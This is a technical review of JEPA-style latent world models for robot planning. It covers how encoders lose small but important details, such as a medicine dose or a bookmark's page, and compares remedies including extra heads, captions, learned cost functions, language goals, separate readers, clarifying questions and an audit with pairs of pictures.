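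This result is compatible with the success of reward heads. Yu and colleagues combined theirs with forward prediction, which rules out the shared latent because the same action would have to lead from it to two different next latents. In Pendharkar's test, the reward depended on both the bit and the action, so the head couldn't predict the reward without the bit. An inverse-dynamics loss left Pendharkar's probe at 52% when the recorded actions were random, but this loss could keep the bit when the actions depended on the bit. Recordings of drivers who stop at red lights might help in the same way, but the car's movement usually reveals the braking already, so the light would add little.

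Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. With the inverse objective, the latents represented the fruit's position poorly, and the agents learned more slowly and reached lower scores. In another version, the paddle needed an open gripper to catch the fruit. The state-only objective failed to capture whether the gripper was open, because a single action determined its next position and the current state didn't help predict it. The forward information objective preserved what the agent needed in both games.

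A JEPA's failures are consistent with the proof, which concerns latents that contain all the predictable information. A JEPA also predicts forward, but its loss doesn't require its latents to contain all of that information. Maximising forward information also has a drawback, which Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge. The latents include everything predictable, whether or not anyone needs it, so they would keep the wallpaper as well as a label that stays in view.

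*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) offers a reasonable defense of controllability, arguing that in realistic environments, completing a task usually affects things the agent controls. For example, a driver who ignores a red light may soon be unable to move the car. But the paper accepts that a controllable state is generally not enough for a task like retrieving the red block. It suggests adding reward prediction for tasks where the episode ends as soon as the agent receives its reward.

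Its guarantees also require predicting actions across several steps. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step loss. It notes that such losses can merge two different controllable states, and doesn't claim the guarantees for its own method. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the latent into controllable and uncontrollable parts. The uncontrollable part could include the traffic light, but a planner that compared only the controllable parts would still ignore it.

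### Losses on every patch and at several layers

V-JEPA 2.1 improves local detail without naming any. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspected that V-JEPA 2 represented visible patches poorly because its loss covered only the hidden ones. The encoder could use the visible patches' latents to store information about the whole scene instead of their own content. The researchers therefore added a loss for the visible patches:

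$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visible}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_i}}\, \| P(\Delta, E(x))_i - \bar{E}(y)_i \|_1$$

Here $C$ is the set of visible patches and $d_i$ is the distance from patch $i$ to the nearest hidden one. Patches near a hidden area count more. They also applied the losses to three intermediate layers of the encoder as well as its output. The table shows the results as they added each change, starting with an encoder of 300 million parameters.

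| Version | Objects recognised | Actions recognised | Region labelling (0–100) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 82.2% | 72.8% | 22.2 | 0.682 |
| With loss on visible patches | 72.6% | 62.5% | 33.8 | 0.474 |
| With losses at several layers too | 80.8% | 72.1% | 38.6 | 0.463 |
| With more varied images and videos too | 81.6% | 72.6% | 40.8 | 0.418 |

The loss on visible patches made local information much easier to extract, but recognition scores fell by about ten points. Training several layers recovered most of those points. A larger network and higher-resolution training improved results further.

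In the robot tests, successful grasps rose from six in ten to eight in ten, partly because of longer plans, which had made V-JEPA 2 perform worse. Pick-and-place success stayed at eight in ten despite the better local latents. The remaining failures came from the gripper, which sometimes closed too soon or opened on the way.

This remedy assumes that local structure matters throughout the image. That assumes less than a list of important variables would, so the remedy is attractive for a general-purpose encoder. But the targets still come from a copy of the encoder. If the encoder and its copy both drop the zero that distinguishes "50 mg" from "5 mg", the new loss doesn't rise.

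Freezing the encoder that produces the targets prevents training from making them easier to predict by removing details. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict hidden pixels, froze it, and then trained a second encoder to predict its latents. In planning tests on robot recordings, world models built on the one-billion-parameter second encoder succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2. But training still doesn't reward the second encoder for representing an unpredictable label unless the label helps it predict something else.

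Keeping every detail in case it is needed can also make planning harder, because the planner then has to deal with noise. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared latent and input prediction on observations that mixed useful features with random noise. When reaching the goal took 25 planning steps, input prediction degraded substantially, and latent prediction succeeded noticeably more often.

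### Captions

Captions can make hidden content predictable. In *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a dog in front of a bookshelf. If a mask hides the bookshelf, the visible patches would fit a bare wall just as well. With a caption that mentions the bookshelf, the model can predict what is behind the mask.

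Their model, TC-JEPA, is an I-JEPA whose predictor also receives captions. Each patch can draw on the words most relevant to it, and extra loss terms encourage it to use only a few words and to choose similar ones at each layer. The encoder itself never receives the text, so it works without captions after training. In terms of the earlier derivation, a caption $c$ reduces the variance that remains in the target latent $t$ once the context $x$ is known:

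$$\operatorname{mean}\operatorname{Var}(t \mid x, c) \leq \operatorname{mean}\operatorname{Var}(t \mid x)$$

The caption provides some of the information that the latent variable z would otherwise carry, but it comes from a person or another model. In the parcel example, a caption that included the address would raise the label's $R^2$ from 0 to nearly 1, so keeping the label would add almost nothing to the prediction error.

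Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model to generate captions of about eight sentences per image for ImageNet. The table compares networks of the same size, using linear probes on frozen latents.

| Test | I-JEPA | TC-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Places205 | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 47.6% | 54.8% |
| Region labelling (0–100) | 36.9 | 39.5 |

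The seven-point gain on species is notable because S-JEPA's random z had lowered that score. Captions can evidently help with fine distinctions, though the test only covers categories.

This approach assumes that the captions mention whatever matters. A generated caption for the nurse's tray might well say "several white medicine boxes", which doesn't give the dose. Generated captions would probably also leave out a gas knob that is a few degrees open or a chip in a mug. Even if a caption does state the dose, that mainly removes a reason for the encoder to drop it. The prediction loss would also be low if the encoder left the dose out, so the anti-collapse term has to favour keeping it.

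### Images chosen for the detail

The training images can be changed without changing the loss. Doing so improved Web-DINO's results on text and charts, but Web-DINO learns partly by telling photographs apart, so it can directly use differences in the words they contain. A JEPA that only predicts the representations of hidden patches might gain less from the same images. The JEPAs trained on real handwriting still transcribed it less well than the masked autoencoder did.

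Images may help a JEPA most when they show the consequences of a detail, as videos of board games show the consequences of a die roll. Recordings of a pharmacist sorting boxes by dose would make the dose useful for predicting where each box goes, but photographs of the closed boxes wouldn't.

Somebody still has to choose what to collect. A search for images with text won't find many half-open gas knobs, and training on images of gas knobs won't help the encoder keep batch numbers.

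### The remedies compared

In the table, "shown" means an experiment found that the latents kept this kind of detail better, sometimes only in a toy world. "Expected" means the mechanism should help, but none of the studies above tested this directly.

| Remedy | Written text | Identity | Chance outcomes | Condition cues | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heads | Expected | Expected | Shown | Expected | Shown |
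| Inverse dynamics | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Shown |
| Losses on every patch | Expected | Expected | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Captions | Expected | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Chosen images | Shown | Shown | Shown | Expected | Expected |

The marks for extra heads apply only if someone labels the detail or rewards its correct use, and those for captions only if the text mentions it. Inverse dynamics could help with a gas knob if the robot turned one during training, but not with a crack or a warning light. "Identity" here means differences in appearance, because none of these remedies can recover an object's history from a single photograph.

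Only the experiments with small objects measured planning. The others used probes, image retrieval or questions about images, so they don't show whether the detail would affect a robot's choice. A nurse can't assume that an encoder with a text head will make the planner give the dose more weight than the box's position.

### A list made in advance

All five remedies require someone to decide, before training ends, what kind of detail will matter. Losses on every patch require the least specific decision, but they still favour local structure over whatever else the latent could represent. The person who later photographs the tray or the kitchen may care about a detail that nobody considered.

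A defender of JEPAs can reply that designers don't need to foresee every goal, only the kinds of detail that goals involve. These might include text, the identity, position and number of objects, and whether things are open, on, full, clean or damaged. A head trained to read text can read a batch number that wasn't in its training data. Detectors and text readers could supply many of the labels, and Pendharkar's small test suggests that few may be needed.

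This reply is convincing for a factory or a pharmacy, where the same few differences matter every day and an engineer can add another head when a new product arrives. It is weaker for a home. Someone might photograph a bedside table because a bookmark is at page 212 of a novel. If a robot dusts the table, drops the bookmark and puts it back near the front, the book is still closed, clean, undamaged and in the right place. An encoder trained on the list might give nearly the same latent whether the bookmark is at page 212 or near the front.

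If the list covered 95% of goals and a household robot carried out ten goals a day, it would get a goal outside the list about every two days. The latent cost could be as low for that goal as for the others, so the owner might not notice the mistake until they opened the book.

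## Stating and checking the goal so that the detail counts

The person who photographs the bedside table knows that the bookmark matters, even if nobody who trained the encoder thought of it. They could say so in words, take more photographs or answer a question. Engineers can also change how the planner compares latents, or check the result with a separate program. None of these remedies changes the encoder, so the ones that use only its latents can make an outweighed detail count but can't undo a collision.

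### Costs learned from experience

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that the usual planner ranks its candidates by latent distance alone. A better cost function can therefore change what the robot does.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, learned such a cost for moving a ball through two simulated mazes. In DotWall, a doorway joins two rooms, and plain latent distance can favour a spot just across the wall from the goal over the route through the door. The researchers kept I-JEPA's encoder and the world model frozen and trained a small network, the adapter, to transform each patch latent before the planner compares it with the goal.

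Training begins near the goal, where plain distance already works fairly well. When an episode succeeds, its later observations are usually closer to success than its earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. For an earlier observation $e$ and a later one $l$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; m + c(l) - c(e)\}$$

where $c$ is the adapted cost and $m$ is a margin. The researchers then moved the starting positions further from the goal and repeated the process.

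In 50 trials per maze, success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in the other maze. When the goal was in the other room, success rose from 6 of 25 trials to 24 of 25. A cost function like this might also help with the gas knob, where the plain latent cost rose when the hand reached for the knob. In successful episodes, the hand reaches the knob after leaving the robot's side, so training would lower the cost of having the hand at the knob.

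The same training helps little with a label. If the robot carries the wrong box throughout an episode, the wrong label adds about the same amount to $c(l)$ as to $c(e)$, and these amounts cancel. The method also needs a way to detect when an episode has succeeded. In the mazes, this required only the ball's position, but for a medicine box it would require the dose.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaces straight-line distance with a graph-based estimate of distance along the surface the latents lie on. This change helps most when the goal is physically far from the start. Like the adapter, it mainly improves the choice of route.

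### Keeping the predictable directions

Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, improved LeWorldModel's cost function by leaving out parts of the latent. SIGReg pushes the latents to vary equally in every direction. Jang and Ryoo argue that noise therefore fills the directions for which the encoder has no useful signal. Plain distance counts this noise as much as everything else.

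They fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts each latent from the one before. If the latents follow a standard Gaussian distribution at every step, and each depends only on the previous one, then

$$s_{t+1} \mid s_t \sim \mathcal{N}(A s_t,\; I - AA^{\top})$$

In a direction that $A$ multiplies by $\lambda$, the leftover variance is $1 - \lambda^2$. For $\lambda = 0.99$ it is about 0.02, so the next value is nearly certain, and for $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 0.99. Jang and Ryoo kept the $k$ most certain directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U_k$, and measured distance only along those:

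$$\text{cost} = \| U_k^{\top}(\hat{s}_T - s_g) \|$$

Here $\hat{s}_T$ is the predicted final latent and $s_g$ is the goal's latent. When the planner looked twice as far ahead as usual, success rose from 60% to 96.7% in a two-room task, from 42% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze, and by 15.3 points in a larger maze. Success improved little or not at all in tasks that involved pushing a block, moving a cube or posing an arm.

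Jang and Ryoo describe the remaining directions as reflecting "task-relevant dynamics", but fitting $A$ requires neither actions nor goals, so the method again selects for predictability. This may help with a label that is in the latent and stays in view throughout each recording. Its $\lambda$ is close to 1, so the projection should keep it and remove some of the noise that competes with it. But the projection seems less certain to keep a label that the gripper often covers, and the face of a die that people keep throwing would be among the first things it removes. A cost restricted to whatever moves, or whatever the robot controls, would remove the still label too.

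The cube task shows what a projection can lose. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear probe on LeWorldModel's 192-number latent.

| What the probe reads | 32 most certain directions | 32 random directions | 128 most certain | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's position, left to right | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cube's height | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| State of the gripper | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

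With 32 directions, the cost would account for where the cube is on the table but not for whether the robot has lifted it. The full latent contained the cube's height, so the projection would have removed it.

Whether projection helps also depends on how the encoder avoids collapse. A version of the model trained without an anti-collapse term succeeded in 52% of trials both with and without projection. V-JEPA 2 has no such term, so projection may not help there either.

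### Goals in words

A goal stated in words can include a detail that matters, such as the bookmark, and leave out one that doesn't, such as the afternoon light. Strohm and colleagues tested such goals on SLIM, using the repaired LeWorldModel whose latents kept the pusher and the objects. They trained a language head, a network of about a million parameters, to turn the current latents and a sentence into a goal latent. The planner used this goal latent in place of one from a goal picture.

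When the task was only to drive to a coloured zone, the language head succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 100% for goal pictures. It might have learned where targets usually are without using the colour word, so the researchers swapped the two zones to put the wrong colour in the usual target position. In all 300 trials, the pusher ended closer to the zone named in the sentence, and it succeeded 252 times, compared with 253 without the swap.

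Pushing an object was much harder. The researchers also tried splitting each push into three stages, with a picture or a sentence for each stage. The table gives success rates from this later round of tests, so the goal-picture score for driving differs slightly from the one above.

| Goal | Drive to a zone | Straight push | Steered push |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| One sentence | 84% | 4% | 4% |
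| Three pictures | 99% | 62% | 55% |
| Three sentences | 82% | 25% | 25% |

Three sentences did about as well as one picture on the pushes, but most of that gain disappeared when the sentences used nouns missing from the training data. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) describes a model that also turns an instruction into a series of intermediate goal latents and predicts them again as the scene changes.

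However, stating the goal in words can't recover a dose that the encoder has discarded, because a language head learns by matching the latents of pictures. If the encoder gives a 5 mg box and a 50 mg box the same latent, the sentences "fetch the 5 mg box" and "fetch the 50 mg box" have the same training target, and the head learns to ignore the number.

Strohm and colleagues also mention the difficulty that a sentence describes a set of acceptable outcomes, while the head returns only one latent. For "put any mug on the desk", a head trained on squared error would tend to return an average of many mugs, just as it would average the faces of a die.

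*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) tests a goal that specifies even less, only an object's target position, in models that use three-dimensional points instead of pictures. A small network turned the position into a goal latent, and planning succeeded as often as with a full observation of the goal. In the cube task, the goal didn't specify the arm's position, and the network did up to 10 points worse when it didn't also receive the current latent. It could presumably use that latent to fill in a plausible arm position. A similar network for photographs might keep today's light and crumbs in the goal latent and change only what the user mentioned.

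### More pictures, and pictures of mistakes

If the nurse supplies five photographs of correctly filled trays, the dose is the same in all of them, but the light and exact positions vary. A planner could give more weight to what stays the same. If a goal has several acceptable versions, the planner could use the distance to the nearest picture, so that a blue mug counts as a success if any picture shows one.

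Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used this kind of evidence in demonstrations of a robot arm's movements. Features that people attend to vary little between demonstrations, so a steady feature was probably intended. Variation is harder to interpret. If someone carries a coffee cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not mind how close it gets, or they may be concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In photographs, a feature that stays the same can also mislead, because five pictures taken on the same table make the table seem important.

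A picture of a mistake is more specific. Suppose that $g$ is the latent of the correct tray and $b$ is the latent of the same tray with the wrong dose. The planner could add a term for the direction in which they differ:

$$\text{cost} = \|\hat{s}_T - g\|^2 + \mu \left( (\hat{s}_T - g) \cdot \frac{b - g}{\|b - g\|} \right)^2$$

A large $\mu$ penalizes even a small difference in dose heavily. With only one pair of pictures, it would also amplify any accidental difference between them, such as a shadow, so the nurse would need several pairs. If $b = g$, there is no direction to amplify.

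The best evidence on near misses comes from reward models, which score videos by how well the robot carries out an instruction. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, kept the videos and changed the instructions to be slightly or completely wrong. They also cut some videos short, and produced 54,135 examples in total. None of the 22 vision-language models they tested scored all kinds of task well.

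*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) describes using deliberately collected failures to adapt a reward model called Robometer, which then helped to train a robot on three tasks. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer, and in 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions, depending on where the failures came from. Guiding the arm through mistakes by hand worked best, but videos of a person's hands making the mistakes, and simulated failures, were competitive and much cheaper.

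The original Robometer's errors resemble those of latent distance. In a cup-stacking task where some cups were already stacked, it predicted that the task was about half complete before anything had moved. Training with it lowered the robot's success from 45% to 5%. It also gave a failed pouring attempt a score of 0.77, compared with a human score of 0.4, apparently because the cup had moved in the right way.

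These reward models score videos and train robots by trial and error, so the results don't show how much near misses would help a planner that compares latents. But the adapted versions used only five or ten examples per task from each source, which suggests that a few well-chosen mistakes can be informative.

### Separate readers

A text reader, a gauge reader or a program that matches particular objects can work on the camera's original picture. Such a tool is the only remedy here that can get around a collision without the user's help, because it doesn't depend on the latent. It can also use more pixels. If the nurse's photograph of the tray is 4,000 pixels wide, the digits are about 30 pixels high, compared with two in the encoder's version.

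Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics model read instruments such as pressure gauges correctly 86% of the time, up from 23% for the previous version. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model could zoom in and run code to measure the needle's position. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) explains that reading an instrument combines precise local perception with simple arithmetic, such as working out the interval between marks.

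Moving instruments are harder to read. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families did not read them reliably enough for safety-critical monitoring. Google has since released a successor that works on continuous video (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It identifies when an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It is less accurate at judging how far along a task is, choosing the correct level out of five 57.4% of the time.

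Adding a reader to the planner's cost is awkward because the reader needs a picture, and the candidate outcomes exist only as predicted latents. Instead, the reader can find the 5 mg box in the current camera image before planning starts. A tracker then follows that box, and the cost penalises plans that move a different one. The visual prompts that helped a robot choose its user's slippers worked in much the same way.

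A reader can also check the final picture. This check is easy to add to any planner, but it finds a mistake only after the robot has made it. The nurse can swap a wrongly placed box, but a robot can't undo pouring the wrong liquid into a bottle. The check must also reject near misses. According to *Robometer* (2026), a robot trained with RoboReward's model often dropped corn into various parts of a dish rack instead of into the pot.

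Separate readers have the same weakness as extra training heads, since somebody has to choose them, but they are much easier to add later. An engineer can install a text reader in an afternoon without retraining the encoder. A general vision-language model can also answer unplanned questions, such as which page the bookmark is at, if the camera can see it.

### Asking the person

When a photograph leaves open whether any mug will do, the quickest remedy may be to ask. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has the robot ask only if the information it expects to gain is worth more than the cost of interrupting. A simple version of this rule uses the harm of a mistake. If the robot's best guess is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $q$, it should ask when

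$$\epsilon L > q$$

Suppose that bringing the wrong mug is as annoying as being asked three questions. A robot that is 80% sure should bring the mug without asking, because $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ is less than 1, the one question it would ask. If giving the wrong medicine is as bad as being asked a thousand questions, a robot that is 99% sure should still ask.

What the robot asks also matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out from demonstrations which features the person probably neglected. It then shows the person two possible movements that differ in those features, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to someone, and tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way let the robot learn people's preferences up to 30.8% better than the standard method did when there were few questions. In a user study,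 the choice of questions and the explanations each helped, and they worked best together.

The method needs a list of candidate features. A more basic problem is that a robot that uses only latents can't distinguish two boxes with the same latent, so it has no reason to ask about them. If two plans have nearly the same latent cost but a separate text reader finds different text on the boxes they would move, the robot could show the nurse both boxes and ask which dose is right.

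### An audit with pairs of pictures

Before relying on any of this, the nurse or an engineer can measure whether the planner's cost is sensitive to the details that matter by extending the earlier four-picture check for the medicine tray. They photograph the goal scene, then change important details one at a time, and then make several harmless changes, such as moving a box by 1 cm or dimming the lamp. They photograph the scene after each change and then restore it. A last photograph of the restored scene measures camera noise. They then use the planner's cost to calculate the distance between each picture's latent and the first picture's.

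If $g$ is the first picture, $g'$ shows an important change and the pictures $h$ show harmless ones, the result is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\|E(g') - E(g)\|}{\max_h \|E(h) - E(g)\|}$$

A ratio below one means that a harmless difference can outweigh the detail. The numbers below are invented.

| Change to the tray | Distance from the first picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (camera noise) | 0.02 | |
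| Lamp dimmed | 0.30 | |
| Box moved 1 cm | 0.40 | |
| 50 mg box instead of 5 mg | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Seal broken on one box | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Box of a different shape | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Box missing | 1.60 | 4.00 |

The audit flags the dose and the seal, but they may need different remedies. The dose changes the latent more than camera noise does, so a cost function that gives the dose at least eight times as much weight might be enough. This test can't distinguish the broken seal from noise. A probe trained on many pairs might still find it, but checking the original picture separately is safer.

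A ratio above one isn't a guarantee either. If a box is 1 cm out of place and the lamp is dim, these two harmless changes could add up to 0.70, more than the 0.50 for a box of the wrong shape. The shift is usually more serious, because plans differ in where they put the box, while the dim lamp adds a similar amount to every plan's cost. A result for one pair of doses may not hold for another pair, or for a box in the corner of the frame, so the nurse should test several pairs and positions.

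These distances come from real pictures, but the planner compares predicted latents, which may have lost more detail. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also compared rendered pictures with the goal picture, to study the cost function separately from prediction errors. An engineer can include those errors by running the predictor on recorded actions that lead to the right box and to the wrong one, then checking which predicted latent is closer to the goal.

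The audit can't detect a difference in history or a detail that nobody thought to test. An engineer could partly automate the search for overlooked details by using an image editor to make hundreds of small changes to a goal picture, then listing the ones that hardly move the latent. The owner could check that list for changes that matter, which might include a change to a label or a warning light. But editing a photograph of a closed book wouldn't reveal that the bookmark had moved from page 212 to page 30, unless one of the edits changed how far along the pages it stuck out.
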